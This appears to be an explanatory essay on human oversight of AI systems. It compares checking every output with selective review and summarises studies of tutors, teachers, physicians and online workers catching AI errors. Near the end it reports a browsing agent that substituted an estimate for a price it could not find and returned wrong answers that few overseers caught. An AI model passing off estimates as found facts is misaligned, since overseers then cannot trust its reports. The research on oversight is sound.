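# Checking Every AI Output, and the Alternatives: How Well Each Finds Errors and How Experts Experience the Work

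## What does it mean to oversee an AI system rather than do its task?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring what the system produces and intervening when something is wrong. Hospitals, employers and universities use it when software takes over decisions that people used to make and a mistake could seriously harm someone. The person who does this work, the overseer, is very often an expert in the task the software now performs, such as a radiologist who checks automated readings of scans. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that proposals for such oversight typically do not specify what it should involve.

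In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants in a series of design workshops the case of a university tutor checking exam grades. Forty students have taken a programming test with four questions, and an automated system has graded every answer using the professor's grading scheme. The university's examination rules require a human to check whether the grades are right. The professor, reasoning that checking should be faster than marking, has set aside twenty minutes for all 160 answers, which allows seven and a half seconds for each.

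One of the sample questions shows what a single check involves. It asks when a short function finishes. The function takes two whole numbers, x and y, and returns y if x equals 5; otherwise it subtracts 2 from x and starts again. The model answer is that it finishes when x is odd and at least 5. (An even x skips 5 and keeps falling for ever, as does any x that starts below 5.) The scheme gives one point for saying when the function finishes and one for saying when it does not. The sample student writes that it finishes whenever x is 5 or more and runs for ever whenever x is below 5, and the system has awarded 0 points out of 2. The student overlooked the even numbers and so loses the first point. But the statement about values below 5 is true, though incomplete, and a lenient marker might give something for it. To decide, the tutor has to think the function through and then judge how strictly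 to read the scheme, which takes much longer than seven and a half seconds.

### Two layers of work

Thinking the function through is marking, whereas oversight is deciding which of the 160 scores to check that way and what to do when one is wrong. Redoing an item can serve oversight, but it is one means among several, and the two activities have different goals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the exam, the grading system, anyone who marks with its help, and the rules and deadlines for marking. The oversight layer has its own task, staff, tools (if any) and constraints, including the twenty minutes.

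The goal of marking is to give every answer the right number of points, whereas the goal of oversight, as Gaube and colleagues define it, is to "sufficiently" mitigate the risks of using the system. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A wrong fail therefore matters much more than a wrong half-point that changes nobody's grade, and a tutor who oversees the system but feels bound to get every half-point right is still pursuing the goal of marking.

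Oversight so defined has two components, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continually observing the system's behaviour and outputs against some benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. The overseer need not check every output. For example, a tutor who tallies the points for question 3 and notices that thirty students got zero is monitoring. When monitoring turns up a risk, the overseer assesses it and decides whether to intervene. She may correct a score, hold back the results, pass a case to someone else or ask for a change to the system, but she may well decide to do nothing. An intervention changes what she is monitoring, so the four steps of monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening form a loop.

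Monitoring can fail in three ways. The tutor may lack the relevant information, for instance because her screen shows the scores but not the answers. She may have the answer in front of her but not notice that the word "odd" is missing. Or she may notice but draw the wrong conclusion because she misremembers what the scheme allows. These failures need different remedies, and telling her to look harder addresses the second at most.

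The tutor also need not be the only overseer. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The tutor who corrects a score before the student sees it belongs here.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many outputs, and its interventions alter the system or the way people use it. A lecturer who compares the automated marks of several terms and rewrites the grading instructions would be doing this.
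- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In the exam case it might fall to an examination office with the power to suspend automated grading.

One person can hold several of these roles, and information has to pass between them. If the tutor finds the same mistake in nine answers, correcting the scores helps those nine students, but telling the lecturer may help everyone who takes the test next year.

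### Approving and correcting

If the marks cannot go out until the tutor has signed, she is part of the grading process, not an outside observer as the description so far suggests. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for such cases, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without her, she is "in the loop" and works as a gate. If the outputs take effect anyway but she can stop or change them, she is "on the loop" and works as a switch.

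Suppose the university changed its rules so that the marks appeared on the student portal at noon on Friday unless the tutor objected. Her work would look the same as before. But if she fell ill on Thursday, every student would get whatever mark the system had decided, whereas under the old rule none would get a mark. This example supports Baum and Laux's view that the human's role changes in kind between approval and veto, though a well-known older scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring steps in a gradual transfer of authority to the machine.

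In the exam case, the tutor's signature is a gate for the pile as a whole, but for any single mark she is closer to a switch, since the mark goes out as the system set it unless she changes it. Baum and Laux class a required sign-off as a gate, yet they list the release of decisions after batch review as a form of correction. These classifications are consistent only if the answer depends on which process one is asking about, a point they make elsewhere. The single mark matters more in practice because the errors are in individual marks.

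An overseer can also make corrections at other times. She can review last term's marks and use what she finds to improve the next round, though this comes too late for the students already graded. Or she can set limits beforehand, such as a rule that the system may never fail a student on its own.

A required sign-off might provide no oversight. Suppose two tutors each sign the same pile of AI-marked answers without changing a mark. One has read the answers carefully, and the other has been on the telephone. If the system made no mistakes, the signed piles are identical. But if a mark had been wrong, the first tutor would probably have changed it and the second would not. For Baum and Laux, much of effective oversight consists in this readiness to correct errors, even when there are none to correct. The second tutor is still causally necessary, since no student gets a mark without her signature,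 but she protects no one from a wrong mark because she would sign whatever the system produced.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as meaningful only when it improves the quality of decisions, rather than serving as a procedural formality. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority responsible for data protection in the EU's own institutions. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect still automated, and some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The tendency behind this, letting a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence, is called automation bias.

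A signature with no real check behind it can be worse than a waste of time, because other people rely on it. The EDPS notes that both the organisations that use such systems and the people subject to their decisions may assume that a human operator will catch anything that goes wrong. The professor sees that the pile is signed and doesn't check it. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

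Baum and Laux allow that one person may both approve outputs and oversee them, but they expect the combination to cause trouble, because a person whose action keeps the process running may lose the critical distance that oversight requires. They suggest placing an independent overseer at another layer, or building the system so that it shows where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark, though they say neither measure removes the tension between the two roles.

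### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to mitigate risk and derive four conditions that the overseer must meet.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The tutor has it if her changes to a score reach the student's record. She lacks it if the examination office imports the system's original file and ignores her edits. Sterz and colleagues call options like this pseudo-options, and they can be hard for the overseer to recognise. Some overseers have no such power at all. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual replaced the usual results with school grades standardised by an algorithm, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory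 group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. For the function question, she needs to know that even numbers never reach 5, how the scheme treats an incomplete answer, and what will happen if she changes the score. Her knowledge need not be perfect, but it has to be available in the time allowed. At seven and a half seconds per answer, an expert may be no better placed than a novice.

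Self-control, the next condition, means that the overseer can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Drunkenness and exhaustion are the obvious ways to lose it, but Sterz and colleagues also include work so uneventful that a normal person can't keep her mind from wandering. A tutor has lost self-control in this sense, through no fault of character, if she reaches the 130th answer late at night and finds that she has read the last ten without taking them in.

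Finally, the overseer must have the right intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for other interests. A tutor whose main aim is to get home does not meet this condition, and neither does one who uses the review to raise her friends' marks. The rules tutors work under can also distort good intentions. If tutors must justify in writing every score they change but none they leave unchanged, a tutor who doubts a mark has a reason to leave it alone.

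Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This is awkward for the university, because if twenty minutes are too few for the tutor to know which marks are wrong, then on this account she is not morally responsible for the errors she misses, regardless of what she has signed.

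The conditions are deliberately vague. The knowledge an overseer needs depends on the setting, effectiveness comes in degrees, and how effective oversight must be remains an open question. The list is therefore mainly useful for working out why oversight failed. It doesn't show how often a tutor who seems to meet all four conditions will find a wrong mark. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, instead call oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, and whether it does so has to be measured.

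### Ways to spend the twenty minutes

The examination rules seem to require per-item review, in which the tutor checks every output. She could do this in the time allowed only by glancing at each answer, since checking them all properly would take her evening. The alternative is selective review, in which she checks only the outputs chosen by a stated rule. At a minute per answer, she can check 20 of the 160 answers in twenty minutes, so the errors she can find depend on which answers the rule selects.

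She could check only the kinds of answers she knows the system grades poorly. For example, if it has trouble with correct answers that are worded very differently from the model answer, she would check the unusually worded answers that got zero and leave the rest. This requires her to know the system's weaknesses, and what she knows must still hold for this exam.

Or she could check the borderline cases, where an error would matter most, or the uncertain ones. A borderline case is an output so close to a consequential cut-off that a small error would change the outcome, such as a test one point below the pass mark. An uncertain case is one to which the system, or some measure computed from it, assigns low confidence. The two are different, although people tend to mention them together. A system can assign high confidence to its scores for a student who fails by one point. Checking uncertain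 cases will miss every confident error, meaning a wrong output to which the system assigns high confidence, and checking borderline cases will catch one only by luck.

The remaining option is a random audit, in which the tutor checks answers chosen at random. This lets her estimate the error rate, the share of all the system's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. It also gives her some chance of finding a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for. It seems an inefficient way to find errors, though. If one score in ten is wrong, twenty randomly chosen answers will contain two errors on average, and about one time in ten they will contain none. She can also combine the rules, for example by choosing five of her twenty answers at random.

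One yardstick for comparing these strategies is the errors they find. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she flags as wrong. Both are necessary, as a made-up example shows. Let 16 of the 160 scores be wrong, and let the tutor find 8 of them, a hit rate of 50 per cent. Let her also "correct" 7 of the 144 scores that were right, a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. She has removed 8 errors and added 7, and the pile goes out with 15 wrong scores where it had 16. In general, if she gets every genuine error right once she has flagged it and spoils every correct score that she flags, her work reduces the number of errors only when

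hit rate × error rate > false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate).

As the system improves, it becomes harder for the tutor to fix more wrong scores than she spoils correct ones. If 2 per cent of the scores are wrong and her hit rate stays the same, she breaks even when she spoils about one correct score in a hundred. In selective review, wrong outputs that were not selected for her to check must also count as misses in the hit rate. A simple count treats all errors alike, so it needs some weighting for the harm they do.

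The other yardstick is what the work is like for the person who does it. Psychologists use the term work design for the content and organisation of a person's tasks, responsibilities and relationships at work. Work design matters for the tutor's own sake, and it also bears on how well the tutor finds errors. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that the effectiveness of oversight cannot be separated from the quality of the work. Two of the four conditions suggest why. Tedium wears down self-control, and it is hard to stay motivated to do a job well when it seems pointless. Still, the two yardsticks may favour different strategies. For example, a tutor might find it satisfying to save students from undeserved fails while answers wrongly given full marks went out unread.

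## What happened when experts were asked to oversee an AI grader?

The exam case comes from a study by Faas and colleagues, who gave the tutor's job to twelve people and then asked how they had done it and how it felt. All twelve had graded tests before and knew the subject. Six were computer science students aged 20 to 23, and six were psychologists around 30, most of them working on a doctorate. They formed four groups of three, with two groups from each field, and each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, the participants spent twenty minutes on the oversight task, wrote their thoughts on sticky notes and sorted the notes together. In the second, they designed an interface on paper to help them do the job in future.

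Participants had fewer answers to check than the 160 in the story. They received printouts of two exercises with 41 answers each, along with a sample solution and the points already filled in. They had twenty minutes for the 82 answers, or 14.6 seconds for each. The answer by the student who forgot the even numbers is about forty words long. Reading it silently at roughly four words a second takes about ten seconds, which leaves a tutor about five seconds to decide whether it is right. Someone who spent a full minute on each answer would get through 20 of the 82, about a quarter.

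OpenAI's language model o4-mini had awarded the points. Its prompt contained the question, the sample solution, the maximum score and the answer, and ended with an instruction to reply with only the points. Participants therefore saw a number without any reasons or indication of how confident the system was.

The answers the psychologists reviewed came from real exams, but for the programming test, o4-mini wrote the answers as well as grading them. Each question had 41 prompts, of which 21 were for an answer worth full marks, 15 for one worth about three quarters and 5 for one worth about half. None were for anything worse, yet the answer about the even numbers got zero, so o4-mini either wrote a poorer answer than requested or marked it too strictly. A tutor who knew how the answers were produced would have had good reason to start with the zeros, but the instructions mentioned only students.

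### Four ways to go about it

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their score with the system's, because they wanted every score to be right. This is the most laborious form of per-item review, and it takes longer than ordinary grading because it adds the comparison. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything", one psychologist complained. Afterwards, people in all four groups said the strategy was inefficient because getting every score right was unachievable.

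After some thought, people in all four groups found it more realistic to check only some of the tests. One idea was to identify the system's strengths and weaknesses and look for points it had awarded unjustly. Participants expected it to do worst on extreme cases, meaning tests with zero points, tests with full points and answers unlike any other. One of the psychology groups added that a quick skim would be enough for this, whereas marking needs a proper reading.

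The rule doesn't quite fit the goal. An answer with zero points can't contain unjustly awarded points, so checking the zeros can only reveal points the system wrongly withheld. The belief that the system does worst at the extremes was also untested. It may have come from the workshop's introduction, which mentioned an argument that humans are better than AI at edge cases and unusual situations. Nobody had told the participants where this grader tended to go wrong, and they could infer little from 82 numbers alone.

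Three of the groups also mentioned fairness as a goal. One of the computer science groups proposed a rule for it, which was to look for students who fail because the system gave them too few points. Under this rule, tutors would review borderline cases only below the pass mark. They would need to know the pass mark and each student's total, but the instructions gave no pass mark, and participants had scores for only two of the four exercises in the story. During the twenty minutes, the rule can hardly have meant more than looking at low scores. It became more exact in the second session, when participants added filters that would show students just below the threshold.

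Finally, people in every group talked about working quickly and having some fun. Both computer science groups would pick the tests that were easiest to check, and one would also pick the most entertaining. Neither criterion depends on where the errors are or whom they harm. Tutors can check more answers if they choose easy ones, but if the system also grades those answers accurately, they will spend their time on the grades that least need correcting. The instructions had asked participants to consider how enjoyable each strategy would be, so the discussion doesn't show that tutors would work this way on a normal day.

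Most participants regraded the work once the timed task began. The other approaches came up largely in the discussion afterwards, and only a few of the published remarks concern something a participant had tried. Faas and colleagues also report which groups raised a point but not how many people did, so "all four groups" could mean four people or twelve.

### How the work felt

Participants reported mostly negative experiences. People in every group felt the system gave them no support, and people in three groups felt it made extra work. Participants described themselves as frustrated, stressed, confused or uncertain, and in three groups as biased. People in one computer science group felt useless, and people in the other felt lazy. People in both fields reported boredom and tiredness.

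One exception was a psychology group that was hopeful about the time such a system might save. Its members also noticed that their mood depended on which of the two exercises the system was grading. Some thought it graded one very well but could make no sense of its scores on the other. Another exception was a psychologist in the other group, who felt less lonely with the system than when grading alone, and safer because the responsibility was shared. People in one of the computer science groups took the opposite view of responsibility. One said that "somebody should be responsible for the grade", and that it couldn't be the AI. Some participants felt this so strongly that they would have finished the checking in their free time or at the weekend.

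Two members of that computer science group had opposite feelings about checking the same set of tests. One concentrated on tests with full marks, which seemed most efficient, presumably because a single flaw is enough to show that full marks are wrong. The only possible grading error on such a test is too many points, so every error this participant found meant taking points from a student, which left the feeling "I screwed them up". The other participant wanted to keep students from failing because of a system error, and had a better time than the rest of the group. This participant felt that "Too many points do not hurt the student", whereas always marking people down seemed somehow wrong.

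The two differed in which direction of error they looked for, and that choice determined whether finding one would be good or bad news for a student. Elsewhere in the discussions, the same group said it was satisfying to spot correct features of an answer that the system had missed, such as the true statement about values below 5 in the answer that got zero. Faas and colleagues list searching for unjustly awarded points among the approaches that participants experienced more positively, but the only participant they quote about taking such points away felt bad about it.

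Two people in one group are weak evidence, and temperament may partly explain the contrast between them. If the contrast holds more widely, though, satisfying work and thorough oversight may not go together. A tutor who follows her feelings will correct grades that are too harsh and leave those that are too generous. That may be defensible in a first-year programming test, but much less so in a nursing exam, where an undeserved pass can harm patients.

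### Why they slid back into marking

One psychologist knew that the job was to oversee the system, but explained that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". The sheets looked like those used for grading. Another member of the same group thought the shift to overseeing the system would have been easier with more information about it. That seems right, and the lack of information may explain more than habit does. A person who has only a question, a sample solution, an answer and a score can check the score only by marking the answer. To do anything else, they would need more information, such as the distribution of scores or the system's reasons.

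The wording of the task can't have helped either. "Your job is to grade a test", the instructions began, and the automated system came in two sentences later as a support. Only after that did participants read that the university required a human to check its work. Some of the confusion about roles that Faas and colleagues observed may therefore come from their own script. (A real professor might well put it the same way, of course.)

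From the discussions, Faas and colleagues derived four things that overseers need from an interface:

- a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks
- insight into what the system can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a way to contribute something meaningful
- contact with other overseers and, for some participants, with the AI as a kind of colleague

The paper prototypes show how these needs could be met, and several of their features are meant to keep the tutor from regrading everything. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test and provided only one button to finish the whole task. An accept button beside every test would require the tutor to decide on every test, which she can do only by marking it herself. Without those buttons, a score stands unless she changes it, but nobody can tell afterwards whether she read the score and agreed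 with it or never looked at it.

All four groups added ways to sort or group the tests, so that the tutor would start with a selection instead of the first test in the pile. One group put special cases in a separate area, with a progress bar for each kind, and another offered a filter with several criteria. Both computer science groups also included a reminder to finish after a set period, and one psychology group included a reminder to take breaks.

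That psychology group also separated finding errors from fixing them. To fix a score, the tutor has to mark the test herself, and once she has started she may well carry on with the next one. In the group's design, she would note the error and leave the correction for later. Some participants had noticed that being able to change a grade directly tempted them to take over the grading, so they removed the option. One group proposed that the tutor should instead ask the system to evaluate a test again with additional instructions. This keeps her out of the marking, but it leaves the correction to the system that made the mistake, and she has less of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power than a tutor who can change the score herself.

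To understand the system better, three groups asked for confidence scores. There were also requests for the passages that had decided an answer's score, the system's general grading policy, and the results of grading the same answer with several different prompts. One psychologist would begin with the scores the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most". Choosing tests this way also gives the work meaning, because she can believe she makes a difference on the tests she opens. Whether she would be right depends on how well the confidence scores predict the errors.

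All the groups drew progress bars, though one later removed its bar. Faas and colleagues warn that showing an overseer how many tests she has not re-evaluated could overwhelm her or change how she understands her role. A tutor who sees "62 tests unchecked" may feel that she ought to check them. Some groups also added social features. One computer science group invented a "Board of Shame" where tutors could post odd or funny answers, which its members expected to be very motivating. One of the psychology groups gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, but Faas and colleagues caution that an overseer who treats the system as a colleague may become biased in its favour.

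No one has used any of these prototypes to check a pile of tests. They are based on what twelve people thought would have helped them. That is useful for generating ideas, but people can be wrong about what would change their own behaviour. For example, a tutor might still read every answer even without an accept button.

### What participants heard beforehand

Before the participants saw any tests, the organisers told them that such work "can be very tiring, frustrating, and hard". They explained that organisations only use AI systems that are very good, so errors are difficult to find. They also said that, according to the evidence, the argument for human oversight is flawed and people do not make the systems more accurate. They said the study aimed to find out which goals are achievable and motivating, and how an interface could help people set realistic goals.

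The results closely resemble this introduction. Participants reported feeling tired, frustrated and useless, and said that checking everything was unachievable and that a better interface would steer them towards smaller goals. Psychologists call cues like this introduction demand characteristics. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) define them as cues that can inform participants about the hypothesis and influence their behaviour, and note that studies involving computers often don't control for them.

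Researchers disagree about how much such cues matter. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effect sizes from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately revealed the hypothesis to participants. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), though the effects varied a good deal. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), which covered 2,254 people, those who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study's purpose, but the researchers found no evidence that they behaved, judged or felt differently.

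Neither result carries over easily to the workshops. The online experiments used a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and a measure of attitudes towards a group. Faas and colleagues had people describe their feelings to each other in a room with a moderator, minutes after hearing which feelings to expect. That warning probably had some influence, but the study had no comparison group with a neutral introduction, so it is unclear how much of the reported frustration came from the warning and how much from the work.

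The warning doesn't explain why most participants started by regrading everything, since the organisers had just said that human checking fails to improve accuracy, though the sentence about their job being to grade might explain it. Nobody had suggested that participants would feel guilty about taking points away, or that the layout of the sheets would bring back old habits. Those remarks are specific and unprompted, so they deserve more weight than the statement that the task was tiring.

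Similar scepticism appears in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which followed 19 school teachers who tried out an AI grading platform. The teachers valued its quick written feedback but distrusted its automated scores and stressed the need for human oversight. Distrust of a machine's marks is therefore not limited to one workshop script, though this study provides little evidence about how it feels to check them.

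The study was also limited to twelve people, almost none of whom had any experience with AI support for grading, and they did the task only once, for twenty minutes. They may have been describing the irritation of doing something unfamiliar. Faas and colleagues, citing earlier research, expect the negative experiences to grow stronger with time. In their later three-month field study, however, tutors overseeing a different system found the work repetitive but mostly tolerable.

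The analysis also relied heavily on the researchers' judgement. Three of them coded the video recordings without transcripts, and two of the three had run the workshops they coded. They drew on existing theories of work while coding, which is legitimate in this kind of analysis but makes it less surprising that the themes matched such a theory. Faas and colleagues called the resulting design framework "generalizable" in the preprint, but in the abstract of the version accepted for a 2026 conference they claim only "increased transferability" compared with the participants' own requirements.

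### Inefficient or ineffective?

Faas and colleagues write in their introduction that participants found regrading "ineffective and frustrating". The psychologist quoted above complained only that it wasn't efficient. A check that takes too much time for what it achieves is inefficient, but it is ineffective only if wrong scores get past it.

The workshops didn't measure how well any of the four approaches works. Faas and colleagues don't report how many of the 82 scores were wrong, how many of the wrong ones participants noticed, or how many correct scores they would have changed, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate for any approach. Participants' preferences reflect how the approaches felt or how they imagined them to be. A tutor who skims the full-mark tests may feel efficient and miss nearly every error. For the psychology exam, the human examiners' original marks might have served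 as a benchmark, if the researchers had access to them.

The time limit makes the participants' verdict on regrading even harder to interpret. The instructions gave them twenty minutes for all the tests, or under fifteen seconds an answer, which was too little for a full check. The same instructions told them not to worry about doing the task as well as possible, and Faas and colleagues say that there was "no direct time pressure". But the participants' finding that they couldn't check everything is still better evidence about the time allotted than about per-item review.

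If the tutor had a whole evening for the 82 answers, she might regrade them all and catch most of the wrong scores. Per-item review would then be effective but save no work. Or, even with enough time, she might see a zero next to an answer and persuade herself that the score was right. To find out which happens, researchers have to know in advance which outputs are wrong and count how many the overseers catch.

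## How many errors do people catch when they check every output?

The easiest way for researchers to know which outputs are wrong is to plant the errors themselves. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), in which 1,339 Greek schoolteachers each reviewed one piece of graded student work. The work had five answers, and a list beside them showed whether each was right or wrong. The grade was 5 out of 10, which was always three points off. In the harsh version four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8, and in the lenient version only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. They then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

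A teacher who left the 5 unchanged ended up three points from the fair grade, and one who doubled the number of right answers matched it. When teachers saw the harsh grade, their average distance from the fair grade was 1.39 points if the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as the algorithm's. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the distance by 22 per cent. They base that figure on a difference of 0.30 points, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and region; the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. For the lenient grade, the averages were 1.94 with the human label and 1.82 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

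The size of the remaining error seems more worrying than the effect of the label, which has attracted most of the attention. Depending on the version, between 46 and 65 per cent of a three-point mistake remained after an experienced teacher had looked at it with the solution alongside. Monash University's *AI blind spot*, a press account of the experiment, correctly reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whoever had made them. However, teachers corrected lenient mistakes less fully than harsh ones.

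Perhaps the teachers disliked taking points away, as one tutor in the grading workshops did. Some may also have seen the mistake and kept the grade on purpose, believing that a struggling pupil deserved more than 2 out of 10. In their comments at the end, teachers wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade. The lenient average may also include teachers who raised the grade even further, since their error could exceed three points.

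The experiment doesn't give a hit rate either. An average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers fixed the grade completely and half left it alone, or that every teacher moved it halfway. The experiment also can't measure false alarms, because every grade was wrong.

Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. They found no reliable effect among older, less qualified or less confident teachers, or among those who taught science. Monash University presents this as the most striking finding, but it is one of the less certain ones. The confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution.

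### Experts who had already done the task

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. EduPanel is a set of three language-model agents that together score a teaching video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, with a particular kind of learner in mind. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored twelve videos on their own. In a second round, they saw the system's score and reasons for each of the 120 judgements, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

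Before the second round, Dong and colleagues replaced some of the system's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the system could be wrong and to verify its scores instead of copying them, but they didn't mention the tampering. They later discarded planted errors that were open to dispute or that nobody could verify from the video alone. They compared the remaining 26 with 80 scores that the system had got right to within a point.

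If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. They flagged undeserved praise somewhat more often (51 per cent) than undeserved criticism (40 per cent). They also flagged larger errors more often, from 29 per cent of those two points off to 41 per cent of those three points off. Even when scores were four points off, the largest error a five-point scale allows, the experts flagged only 55 per cent.

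These experts had watched the video and scored it themselves before they saw the AI's scores, and they still let more than half the errors pass. Most of the tutors in the workshops set out to work the same way, but with a twenty-minute limit. The qualities are hard to judge, however. The experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so an expert who accepts a score two points off may hold a different view of the video.

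Dong and colleagues conclude more optimistically that experts remain able to detect unreliable outputs, but they base this on a different measure. In a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct score, the planted error received the lower agreement rating 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two results are compatible. The average agreement with a planted error was 2.7, near the middle of the scale, which suggests that experts often had doubts but did not object. A manager could use those doubts by treating a rating of 3 as a reason for a second look, though this would produce more false alarms.

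The experts also rarely changed their own scores, revising 21 per cent after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising a rating. This seems reasonable, since an expert who has scored a video correctly should keep her score when the machine shows her a false one. Of the scores that experts revised after seeing planted errors, 17 per cent moved towards the false value. When a tutor starts with the machine's score already filled in, however, doing nothing means accepting any error in it.

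### Doctors and their drafted replies

AI systems now draft replies to the messages that patients send through online portals, and a doctor checks each draft before it goes out. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care physicians. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The medical reference service epocrates gives the range as 13 to 15. So five to seven physicians dealt adequately with each error, a hit rate of 25 to 35 per cent.

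Physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one of them sent at least one reply containing an error. Meanwhile, 75 per cent considered the drafts safe, and 80 per cent agreed that they reduced their mental workload. A false-alarm rate would be difficult to define here, because a doctor may rewrite an accurate draft only to make it sound friendlier.

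*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. But frequent editing is poor evidence that clinicians catch most errors. The drafts also tended to be longer than what clinicians write themselves, and a doctor can cut a reply by half and still leave a wrong instruction in it.

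Checking every output may also take a lot of time. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

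### When a flag costs extra work

The kind of error matters as much as the kind of reviewer, as the largest of these experiments shows. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,784 online workers tables from company reports and asked them whether the greenhouse gas figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had set the figures by hand, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the results came with a wrong figure.

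Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors where the figure had wrong digits, and about 77 per cent of those where the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught 31 per cent of the errors where they had to apply the definitions to see that a figure didn't qualify, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Difficulty applying the definitions also produced false alarms. In one table, 79 per cent of workers rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

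A tutor does both kinds of checking. She can see at a glance that the system has added up a student's points wrongly, but she has to understand the function to see that it has misjudged the answer about even numbers. If her hit rate follows the same pattern, she will catch the mistakes a simple program could have caught and miss many of those the university wanted an expert to find.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the others only had to click. Those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, whether right or wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that took account of the workers' characteristics.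 The requirement to correct therefore did not measurably reduce overall accuracy, although it did make people accept more wrong suggestions, as the abstract reports.

That reluctance would still be a problem where a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another correct the ones the first group flags. One of the psychology groups in the grading workshops separated the tasks in a similar way in its paper prototype, but for a different reason.

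Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. The sceptics among them rejected more figures, so they caught more errors and raised more false alarms, and they were more accurate overall. Recruiting sceptics as overseers on this basis would be rash, because four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured workers who readily rejected figures. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57 per cent, but would score only 2 per cent if one figure in fifty were wrong.

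A bonus of only 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of the workers had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong figures or three correct ones. On average, workers spent 54 seconds on a wrong figure and 55 on a correct one.

### Checking what an agent has done

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to produce an answer, such as searching the web, opening pages and comparing prices. The person who checks the answer usually gets a record of these steps, called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces. Each study involved twelve employees of a large technology firm and Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser.

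In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Of the twelve completed attempts, ten ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer.

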